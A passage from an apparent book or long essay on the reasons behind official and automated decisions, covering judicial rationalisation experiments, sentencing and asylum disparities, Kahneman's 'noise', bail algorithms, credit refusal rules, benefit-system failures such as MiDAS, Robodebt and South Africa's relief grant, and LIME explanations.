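Another of Liu's experiments involved a poor man who injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. Judges who wrote reasons first were more inclined to follow the law on compensation than to reduce the amount out of sympathy. Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on cases where the legal rule conflicts with fairness. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, they note that people expect written reasons to produce stricter adherence to legal norms. That is welcome if the alternative is prejudice, but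 less obviously so if the law leaves room for mercy.

The 2018 article adds an experiment on delegation, in which someone else writes the reasons, much as law clerks draft opinions for American judges. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. This is the most worrying result for an office where an official chooses the outcome and a language model writes the letter, although delegating to a program may not affect people in exactly the same way as delegating to a clerk.

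Writing reasons can improve a decision, but the reasons may still leave out what influenced it. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant. The judges had to give their reasons after the verdict, and they wrote about precedent and policy but did not mention his character. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify biased decisions.

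Officials sometimes leave out a respectable reason. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found in an experiment that precedent significantly influenced Chinese judges' decisions, although in surveys most Chinese judges have said it has little influence on them. The judges in the experiment spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, yet rarely mentioned the cases. Chinese judges may not cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, and this rule made the recorded reasons less faithful.

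### "People do it too"

Some officials sometimes decide first and find reasons later, though none of these experiments shows how often this happens in a real office. That alone does not show that a machine doing the same is no worse, because two letters that misrepresent the real reasons equally can differ in how hard they were to produce and how likely anyone is to discover the misrepresentation.

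Writing a convincing false reason takes effort, and people sometimes fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officials in one office initially decide on 100 mistaken refusals a year but drop 20 because they cannot write a convincing letter, so they send out 80. If a language model can write something plausible in every case, the office sends out all 100. Liu and Li's judges show that a skilled writer can often overcome this difficulty, but whatever protection it gives is lost if a tool removes it.

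Cross-examination can expose a lie or a reason that contradicts the file, but an official who is sincerely mistaken about her reasons will repeat the mistake under oath. This makes cross-examination a weaker argument for human officials than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a hint that helped them solve a puzzle. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. When Maier also gave some of them a useless hint, all of those people credited the useless one instead.

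A program's stated reasons are easier to test than an official's, because an investigator can rerun the program with one fact changed, whereas an official who has already seen the file cannot decide it afresh. Investigators can also test a language model's stated reasons this way, if the office allows it. A claimant who has only the decision letter cannot question the official or rerun the program.

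Personal responsibility may make an official more careful before she decides, because she can expect to be embarrassed or disciplined for a bad reason. She probably has to expect consequences for herself. Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and it made no detectable difference, although the test may have been too weak. An office that uses a language model can accept responsibility for its letters, but the model has no career to protect, so this will improve individual decisions only if someone at the office reads the files and expects to answer for them.

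A model's faults can also affect more people than one official's. An official's dislike of an accent affects the people who come to her desk, and a colleague who hears the appeal may not share it. If one model drafts every letter and tends to invent the same kind of reason, the fault can reach every claimant and may also affect the appeal. Consistent faults are easier to detect if someone collects a large sample of decisions.

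These arguments favour an official who reads the file, struggles with the reasons and knows that a tribunal may question her. They are much weaker for one who pastes the same paragraph into every refusal and is never asked about it. Replacing the second official with a language model might lose very little, and a simple program that printed the income figure and the limit would be better than either.

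## The campaign against inconsistent decisions, 1973 to 2021

Officials who record their true reasons for a decision can still decide similar cases differently from one another. In American federal courts before the late 1980s, such differences could add years to a defendant's prison sentence. Congress set a maximum sentence, often a high one, for most crimes, and the judge could choose almost any sentence below it. The judge did not have to explain the choice, and the defendant usually could not appeal it.

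Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this system in a short book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). After seven years of sentencing people, he called judges' almost unchecked powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a passage that Time quoted. He wanted a commission to write sentencing rules, and he wanted judges to give reasons that an appeal court could review. He also suggested that computers might help judges think in a more orderly way. His evidence, however, was mostly anecdotal.

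### Fifty judges and the same files

Better evidence came a year later, from an experiment that the federal judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how fifty judges each received about thirty presentence reports, the background files that probation officers prepare before a sentence. The first twenty were real files with the names and dates changed. Every judge read the same reports, whereas earlier researchers had compared different judges' sentences in different cases and could not be sure whether the judges or the cases explained the gap.

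In the first case, from a category covering extortion and racketeering, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less, so the spread was not due to a few extreme judges. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison.

The judges knew nobody would serve these sentences, and a few of the sentences were unlawful. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might have exaggerated the disagreement a little. But the experiment also left out a source of variation in real cases, where probation officers write different reports about similar people. Parole would have narrowed the gap in the first case, but the offender would still have waited 6 years and 8 months to be considered for release under the harshest sentence, compared with 1 year under the most lenient.

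The study found very few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen of the cases, and 29 of the 50 had an average rank within three places of the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Judges with more years on the bench did not agree more closely with one another.

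Partridge and Eldridge pointed out that each judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all his sentences, but that the judges could not all have had the same one. Recording reasons is therefore not enough to keep decisions fair. Even if all fifty judges had faithfully recorded their reasons and applied them consistently from case to case, an offender's sentence would still have depended on which judge he got.

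### The Guidelines and their undoing

Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission in 1984, with support from liberals who disliked unequal treatment and conservatives who also disliked lenient judges. Its Guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scored the seriousness of the offence on a 43-level scale, adding points for factors such as a gun or a larger sum stolen, and put the offender in one of six categories based on criminal record. A table gave the sentencing range for each combination of level and category. Level 20 with little or no record, for example, meant 33 to 41 months. A judge who went outside the range had to give reasons, and the losing side could appeal.

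In 1986 Frankel wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that whether the reform would work "remains to be seen", though he was sure it would improve on the chaos it replaced. The reform had modest success. Within the same courthouses, the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from about 17 per cent just before the Guidelines to about 11 per cent in the years after.

The Supreme Court ended the mandatory system in United States v. Booker (2005). The jury's findings about Freddie Booker's drug dealing allowed a sentence of up to just under 22 years under the Guidelines. The judge himself then found that Booker had dealt in more drugs and had obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. To remedy this, it made the Guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range but could sentence outside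 it. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang found that differences in sentencing between judges roughly doubled afterwards.

### Asylum by lottery

Immigration judges, who decide many asylum claims in the United States, are Justice Department employees without a federal judge's job security. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. The article opens by quoting Robert Jackson, who later dissented in the second Chenery case. He told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant" for a judgment to depend on the judge's personality.

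TRAC, a nonprofit group that collects immigration court records, explains in *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* that courts assign cases at random, so judges in one court should receive much the same mix over time. Their decisions can therefore be compared even though they did not receive identical files. Comparisons between cities are less reliable. ABA Journal's *Study*, a news item on the same research, put a Chinese applicant's chances of asylum at 76 per cent in Orlando and 7 per cent in Atlanta, but the applicants in the two cities may have had different kinds of claim.

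Grant rates can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant half their cases have the same rate, even if each would have refused everyone the other accepted. The Second Circuit judges gave very different sentences despite having similar averages, which suggests that this is a real possibility. The asylum figures may therefore understate how much depends on the judge.

The disparities have lasted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) found that one judge in San Francisco had granted 4.8 per cent of claims over six years and another had granted 97.1 per cent.

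### Noise and the error equation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman became interested in such differences while working with an insurance company. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he describes asking roughly fifty underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, to price the same realistic cases. He then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* illustrates the calculation with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, a gap of 55 per cent.

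That was also the median gap among the underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For the staff who decide how much to pay on a claim, it was 43 per cent. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10 per cent.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) treats these results and the sentencing studies as cases of one problem. In the book, noise includes differences between two judges in the same courthouse and between one judge's morning and afternoon decisions.

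The best-known evidence for the second kind is disputed. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate jumped back up after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account.

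*The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that scheduling could produce part of the fall in favourable rulings from 65 per cent to nearly zero. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly short refusals for the end. Hunger or tiredness may still matter, but the size of the fall is poor evidence of how much.

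The case against noise also rests on some simple algebra. Bias is the difference between the average decision and the right one, and noise is the spread of decisions around their own average, measured by the standard deviation. Together they determine the mean squared error, which is what one gets by squaring each official's error and averaging the results:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If the right award is 100 and three officials looking at the same file award 90, 110 and 130, their errors are −10, 10 and 30. The squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The average award is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The awards differ from their average by −20, 0 and 20. The squares of those differences average 266.7, and the noise is the square root of that, about 16.3. The squared bias (100) plus the squared noise (266.7) equals the average squared error (366.7).

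The equation holds because each error is the sum of two differences, the official's award minus the average award and the average award minus the right one. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus twice the product of the differences. The first difference averages to zero across officials and the second is the same for all of them, so the products also average to zero.

If all three officials awarded 110, the mean squared error would drop from 366.7 to 100, even though the average award would be just as wrong. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the claimant who got 90 gains nothing from someone else getting 130.

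However, the improvement depends on which answer everyone settles on. If all three officials copied the most generous one and awarded 130, there would be no noise, but the mean squared error would be 900. An insurer can measure noise without knowing the right premium, but it needs some idea of the right premium to measure bias. Noise is therefore easier to find and remove, and an organisation could remove it while leaving a larger bias in place.

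### In defence of disagreement

Different results are often correct, as when a benefit office pays one household more because it has higher medical costs. The complaint is about differences that depend on which official decides. In principle, one can tell the two apart by giving the same file to another official, who should reach the same decision, and then giving the first official a file with one relevant fact changed, which should change the decision.

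Rules can remove justified differences between decisions along with unjustified ones. *Sentencing*, an encyclopedia article, notes that critics also apply the word "disparity" to identical sentences for offenders whose crimes and characteristics are substantially different. Under the Guidelines, an offender's family ties and work history were ordinarily not relevant, so a single parent and a person with no dependants could fall in the same sentencing range. One can defend that as punishing only the crime, but a judge who thought the child mattered was responding to a factual difference between the two offenders.

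The Guidelines also gave prosecutors more power. The sentencing range depended heavily on the charge and on the facts the prosecutor chose to prove, so a prosecutor who offered to drop a gun charge in return for a guilty plea was in effect negotiating the sentence. Prosecutors do this in private and usually give no reasons that a court can review. Some of the discretion that Congress took from judges therefore went to prosecutors, whose choices were harder to see and would not show up in a comparison of judges.

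Consistent decisions can also repeat one error thousands of times. Under the Guidelines, one gram of crack cocaine counted the same as 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Sentencing Commission came to see this ratio as unjustified, but judges had to apply it. A noise audit of crack sentences in the 1990s could therefore have found close agreement among judges even though the rule was bad. Derrick Kimbrough faced a range of 19 to 22.5 years, while the same weight of powder would have meant less than 9. His judge, sentencing him after Booker, thought this ridiculous and gave him 15 years, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that judges could disagree with the ratio, and Congress reduced it to 18 to 1 in 2010.

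Disagreement between officials can also help individual appeals. A claimant can argue that her refusal needs explaining if another official granted a similar case. If every official refuses such cases, she has nothing to compare hers with, and the same would be true if many offices used one model.

Stephen Legomsky, an immigration lawyer, made the fullest case for tolerating inconsistency in *Learning to live with unequal justice*, a reply to the asylum study. He argued that people sometimes have to accept unequal outcomes because the alternatives are worse. He supported more detailed rules, lawyers for applicants and reasoned opinions that bind later judges, but expected only small gains from them. Quotas or punishments for judges whose decisions are unusual might make decisions much more uniform, but a judge who fears for her job cannot decide independently. *Refugee Roulette* also rejected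 quotas, and recommended better training and more independent appeals.

WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reported Legomsky's fear that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing the outliers. The Trump administration has since done something close to this, although its stated aim was fewer grants. It removed immigration judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38 per cent of the number employed beforehand. Among 130 judges on the bench since 2021, three-quarters now denied a larger share of claims.

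By June 2026 the judges were denying 94 per cent of claims. The dismissals cannot explain all of this, because grant rates had been falling since the Biden administration, and TRAC warns that denial rates also reflect the kinds of case that judges receive. When judges deny nearly every claim, their decisions cannot differ much, so the system can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

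Legomsky's argument is convincing against quotas and dismissals, but it offers much less to the Colombian applicant who drew the 5 per cent judge. Another judge's generosity helps her only if someone else looks at her case, and Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors found that review by the immigration appeals board had eroded. Without that review, her bad luck in drawing that judge goes uncorrected. Disagreement among officials is worth protecting where a reviewer will notice it and ask for an explanation, as the Supreme Court did with the labour board in 1965.

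### Whether algorithms are the cure

Sunstein (2022) wrote in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms "eliminate noise" but can also perpetuate discrimination. Whether an algorithm gives better answers than the officials it replaces is a separate question. The most influential evidence that it can came from bail decisions in New York City.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past arrests to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if a judge released them. They estimated that following its rankings could cut such failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein notes that the strictest judges did not reserve their strictness for the riskiest defendants.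 With the program's rankings, those judges could have achieved the same results while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many people.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back, so the researchers relied on the fact that similar defendants came before judges of differing leniency. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the program choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. This method works only if judges disagree about whom to release, so a city that adopted the program everywhere would lose this way of checking whether it still worked.

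These estimates also hold only if officials follow the program. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, advise officials to ask whether a particular system would demonstrably improve on current practice. In courts, such improvement has been hard to find. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases increased only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. She found no fall in missed court dates or in crime before trial.

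That could mean judges should defer more to the scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found some support for this in another American bail system, where 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have and to overreact less to striking events.

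## Credit scores and coded benefit rules, 1970 to today

American lenders were using formulas to refuse applicants long before researchers tried using them for bail decisions. Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit scorecards in the late 1950s. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as a record of paying on time, and the lender refuses anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. Congress later required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused, so lenders needed a way to identify the reasons for a low total.

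### What a lender has to disclose

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required a lender that turned someone down because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant could find out what was on file and dispute it. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give applicants a right to the lender's reasons as well. The Act is mainly about discrimination, and a lender that has to give a reason will find it harder to hide a discriminatory one. But the Senate committee behind the amendment also hoped that the same letter would show people where their credit was weak (recourse) and let them correct a lender that had acted on wrong information (contestability).

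Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the letter to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, the credit equivalent of "criteria not met". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders' reasons must therefore be faithful, a requirement the Chenery rule never placed on government agencies.

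A refusal letter can still give little detail. A lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board added the applicant's credit score to its model refusal letters for lenders that had used a score, but she still has to get her credit report and check it to find a wrong figure.

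### One score, two letters

In an example with invented numbers, a lender's cut-off is 120 and an applicant scores 100. "Debt use" means the share of her available credit she has used, and "enquiries" means recent requests by lenders to see her credit report.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 60 | 58 |
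| Debt use | 20 | 60 | 30 | 41 |
| Length of history | 30 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Enquiries | 10 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 185 | 112 | 121 |

If the lender measures from the maximum, she is 40 points short on debt use and 35 short on payment history, so the main reason for refusing her is debt use. If it measures from the average applicant, she is 20 short on payment history and 10 short on debt use, so the main reason is payment history. Both calculations are correct. The formula produced a total of 100, but which factor was the "principal" one depends on the comparison someone chooses.

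The CFPB's commentary accepts comparison with the average of all applicants or with the average of applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the cut-off. It also accepts any method that gives substantially similar results to either of these. It does not mention measuring from the maximum, so a lender that did so would have to show that its letters were substantially similar to those produced by one of the two accepted comparisons.

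However, the two approved methods in the commentary can give different results. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 21 points short on debt use and 18 short on payment history, so debt use comes first again. A lender could therefore defend either letter using an approved method.

This matters less when a letter lists both factors, as many would. But measuring from the maximum can also make an applicant's strength a reason for refusal. Her 30 points for length of history are three times the average but 5 short of the maximum, so a letter with four reasons would include her length of history.

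Comparing her with people who just passed seems the best of these methods, because she wants to know why the lender refused her and accepted them. Her shortfalls against that group, minus her lead on one factor, add up to 21 points, close to the 20 she needed. Measured from the maximum, her shortfalls add up to 85, and most of that has nothing to do with the refusal.

The choice affects what she does next. If the letter cites payment history, she will look for a late payment that belongs to somebody else, and if there isn't one, she may have to wait years for her record to improve. If it cites debt use, she will check her balances and could perhaps pay off a card by next month. A lender that chooses one method in advance can't pick the most convenient reason for each applicant, but it could still choose the method that tends to produce letters nobody disputes. Explanation methods for more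 complicated models often need a comparison point too, so they have the same problem.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of features in ways that the lender can't easily interpret. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), this did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons for a refusal, and they could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give accurate ones. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. For instance, "purchasing history" would be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit because of where she shopped.

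The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the *Withdrawn Guidance* list on its website. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts them among 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal "is not necessarily final", according to the bureau's notice, quoted in the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). But in January 2026 the bureau also withdrew guidance on lending to noncitizens and, as CU Times (2026) reported, concluded that nothing beyond Regulation B was warranted.

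So in 2026 American lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or the regulation. They no longer have the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse. A court could easily reach the same conclusion from the regulation, which makes no exception for complicated models, though an applicant would have to sue to find out. (European courts have approached credit scores through data protection law instead.)

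### When programmers make the rules

Benefit software ought to be easier to explain than a credit score, because it usually doesn't predict anything and the eligibility rules are already in the legislation. But someone has to translate those rules into code.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron reported that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule made caseworkers ask people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, although no law required the question. Another denied medical coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

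Citron argued that automated systems make general rules while deciding individual cases, and escape the legal safeguards for both. The programmer who invented an asset limit had in effect made new policy for the whole state without giving the public a chance to comment. A patient could ask for a hearing on her own case, but she would probably argue about her assets rather than the limit itself, and the hearing officer might assume that the computer had applied the law correctly.

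Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision. She also wanted agencies to release and test their code, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. The obvious objection is cost, because American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed partly by weighing the risk of error against the expense to the government. Paying an expert to examine software makes little sense for one claim, but Citron replied that the same fault may affect thousands of people, so courts should count the benefit to all of them.

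That reply is convincing, but some of her proposals would help more than others. Few claimants could use source code. If the refusal letter had included the line "asset limit applied", a lawyer in Colorado could have seen from that alone that something was wrong, and the system could have printed it automatically.

### Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, many of these adults found that the state had cut their annual budgets, some by 20 or 30 per cent. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how officials had worked out the new figures, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU sued and obtained the formula, a statistical one in a spreadsheet. The state had fitted it to past records after discarding about two-thirds of those records because they contained errors or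 made no sense.

The federal judge restored the budgets while the case continued. In 2016 he held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and that the state's notices didn't give them enough information to challenge the result. He ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly, improve its notices, and ensure that participants had someone suitable to help them appeal. The case covered about 4,000 people, hardly any of whom could have found the discarded records on their own.

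Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then replaced their judgment with an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to a long questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could tell her only that the computer had decided.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed errors. The company that installed the algorithm had used a version that left out diabetes problems, and the state's system also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. In 2018 the state court held that the state had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public what it was changing, and barred the state from using it until it had done so. The court did not base its ruling on the errors. Its reasoning was very close to Citron's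 argument that code can be a rule in disguise. The victory was limited, since a state that gives proper notice can still adopt a harsh formula.

From October 2013, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find mismatches between what unemployed people and their employers had reported, and to accuse the claimants of fraud. The state often sent its questionnaire to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. People who saw the questionnaire had to choose their reason for claiming the money from a list, and one of the options was that they needed it. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

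For almost two years, the software made many of these findings without any human review. Lawyers for the unemployed noticed that many clients faced the same unexplained accusation, and sued. When the agency later re-examined 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93 per cent. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review its fraud findings and to stop making them by software alone. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to pay 20 million dollars.

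An accusation of fraud implies intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records does not show. The software therefore had no way to check the recorded reason, which was wrong in most of these cases.

### Robodebt

MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, including weeks when she had earned nothing. Australia spread earnings the same way over whole years, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

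Suppose a woman earns 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She reports no income for those fortnights, which is correct. The tax office's record shows only the total for the year, which is also correct. The software divides it by the number of fortnights:

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500

It then assumes that she earned 500 dollars in every fortnight, including the ones on benefit. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 (a simplified version of the real rules), it concludes that she received 200 dollars too much each time:

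13 × 200 = 2,600

She gets a demand for 2,600 dollars and owes nothing.

Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can hide a real debt if they don't. If a man spends all year on benefit and earns 2,600 dollars in one fortnight without declaring it, his average is 100 dollars a fortnight and the software detects no debt.

The first letters told people about a discrepancy between their tax records and what they had reported, and asked them to check their income online. In the woman's case, the software had created the discrepancy. If she truthfully confirmed that she had earned 13,000 dollars that year, she would help establish a false debt. To disprove the debt, she needed payslips that might be several years old. Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually also asked employers for the details. Robodebt shifted that work to the person accused,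 which let the government increase its reviews from around 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government dropped averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

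A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had also ruled against averaging several times. The department did not appeal those rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. Some people got their own debts cancelled, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

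Officials, not the computer, chose the formula and decided who had to disprove the result. A clerk using the same formula on a calculator would also have reached 2,600 dollars. Automation made it cheap to send the demand to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the employee who might have asked when the woman had worked.

The commission recommended that departments publish plain-language explanations of how they automate decisions. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions. According to Mondaq, 17 per cent (four agencies) disclosed their use of automated decision-making in the official information they must publish. Another 39 per cent mentioned it without confirming that they used it, 43 per cent did not mention it, and none had published a policy on it. Some of the agencies that did not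 mention it may not use it, but the public can't tell which. An amendment to privacy law requires organisations to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults with a monthly income below 624 rand. The social security agency, SASSA, mostly looks for an applicant's name in government databases and compares the deposits in her bank account with the limit. This bank check is about as simple as the one at the invented benefit office. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) nevertheless treats the case as a lesson about artificial intelligence.

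Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these checks. They alleged that the bank check counted some payments within a household twice and registered income that nobody had received. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed. The judge, Twala (2025), found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the check treated every deposit as income, even money an applicant was holding for someone else. The databases were out of date, so a person could lose the grant because of a job she no longer had. The government had argued that applicants should keep its databases up to date, which Twala called absurd.

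Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal, also online, but they could not submit any evidence they had not already given SASSA with their application. The application form had no place for extra evidence. So if a woman's sister had paid 700 rand into her account for safekeeping, the woman could appeal, but she could not send a note from her sister to prove why the money was there. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

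Twala struck down the ban on new evidence and ordered the government to accept applications in person, though he did not require the same for appeals. He limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments. He also invalidated the database and bank checks after concluding that the government kept them partly to reduce the number of people it had to pay.

The evidence for how many people the checks wrongly excluded is rough. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations came in. Those regulations also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to automation. The campaigners relied on a 2021 report that put the false rejection rate at 35 per cent, but its researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and did not count actual mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme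 Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal the campaigners cited a 33 per cent database error rate and a 99 per cent rejection rate for applicants' appeals. The second figure shows almost nothing about whether the original decisions were sound when applicants can't bring new evidence, although an office could normally cite such a figure in support of its decisions.

The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court of Appeal that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis", since about 15 million people were on the system. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that they accepted that old data could exclude people wrongly, but argued that those people could appeal and have the information corrected. Scale is a reasonable argument against having staff examine every application, but a much weaker one for an appeal without evidence, because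 staff would only need to examine documents from people who had been refused and had objected.

Twala's order also has a weakness. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but without either check SASSA would have little to rely on except the applicant's own answers. The campaigners had proposed a narrower alternative, in which SASSA would ignore the bank check's results until it could distinguish income from other deposits. That would have solved the problem of the sister's 700 rand while still allowing SASSA to use bank records later.

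The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that the social development department has since told Parliament that it can't finalise its plans for longer-term income support until the court rules. The government has extended the grant to March 2028.

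## Explanations computed after a machine-learning prediction

Campaigners could find the flaws in South Africa's bank check because it was simple. Nobody can read a complex machine-learning model that way, so computer scientists have developed methods that derive an explanation from the model's outputs without changing the model. The best-known methods explain different things, and a person challenging a refusal can go wrong by mistaking one kind of explanation for another.

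### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". One of their examples was a program that sorted internet messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why the program put a message in the atheism group, LIME deletes words from it at random, thousands of times, and records the program's output for each altered version. It then looks for a short formula, a weighted sum of a few words, that comes close to reproducing those outputs. In symbols, it picks the formula g that minimises

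Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered message, f(z) is the program's output for it, and g(z) is the formula's output. The weight π(z) is larger for messages closer to the original, so the formula describes the program only near that message.

The program was right about 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On websites about religion, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower in the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the websites, at 69.0 per cent. People with no expertise in machine learning could usually tell from the explanations which version would do better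 on the websites.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model then classified almost anything in front of snow as a wolf. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME highlighted, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

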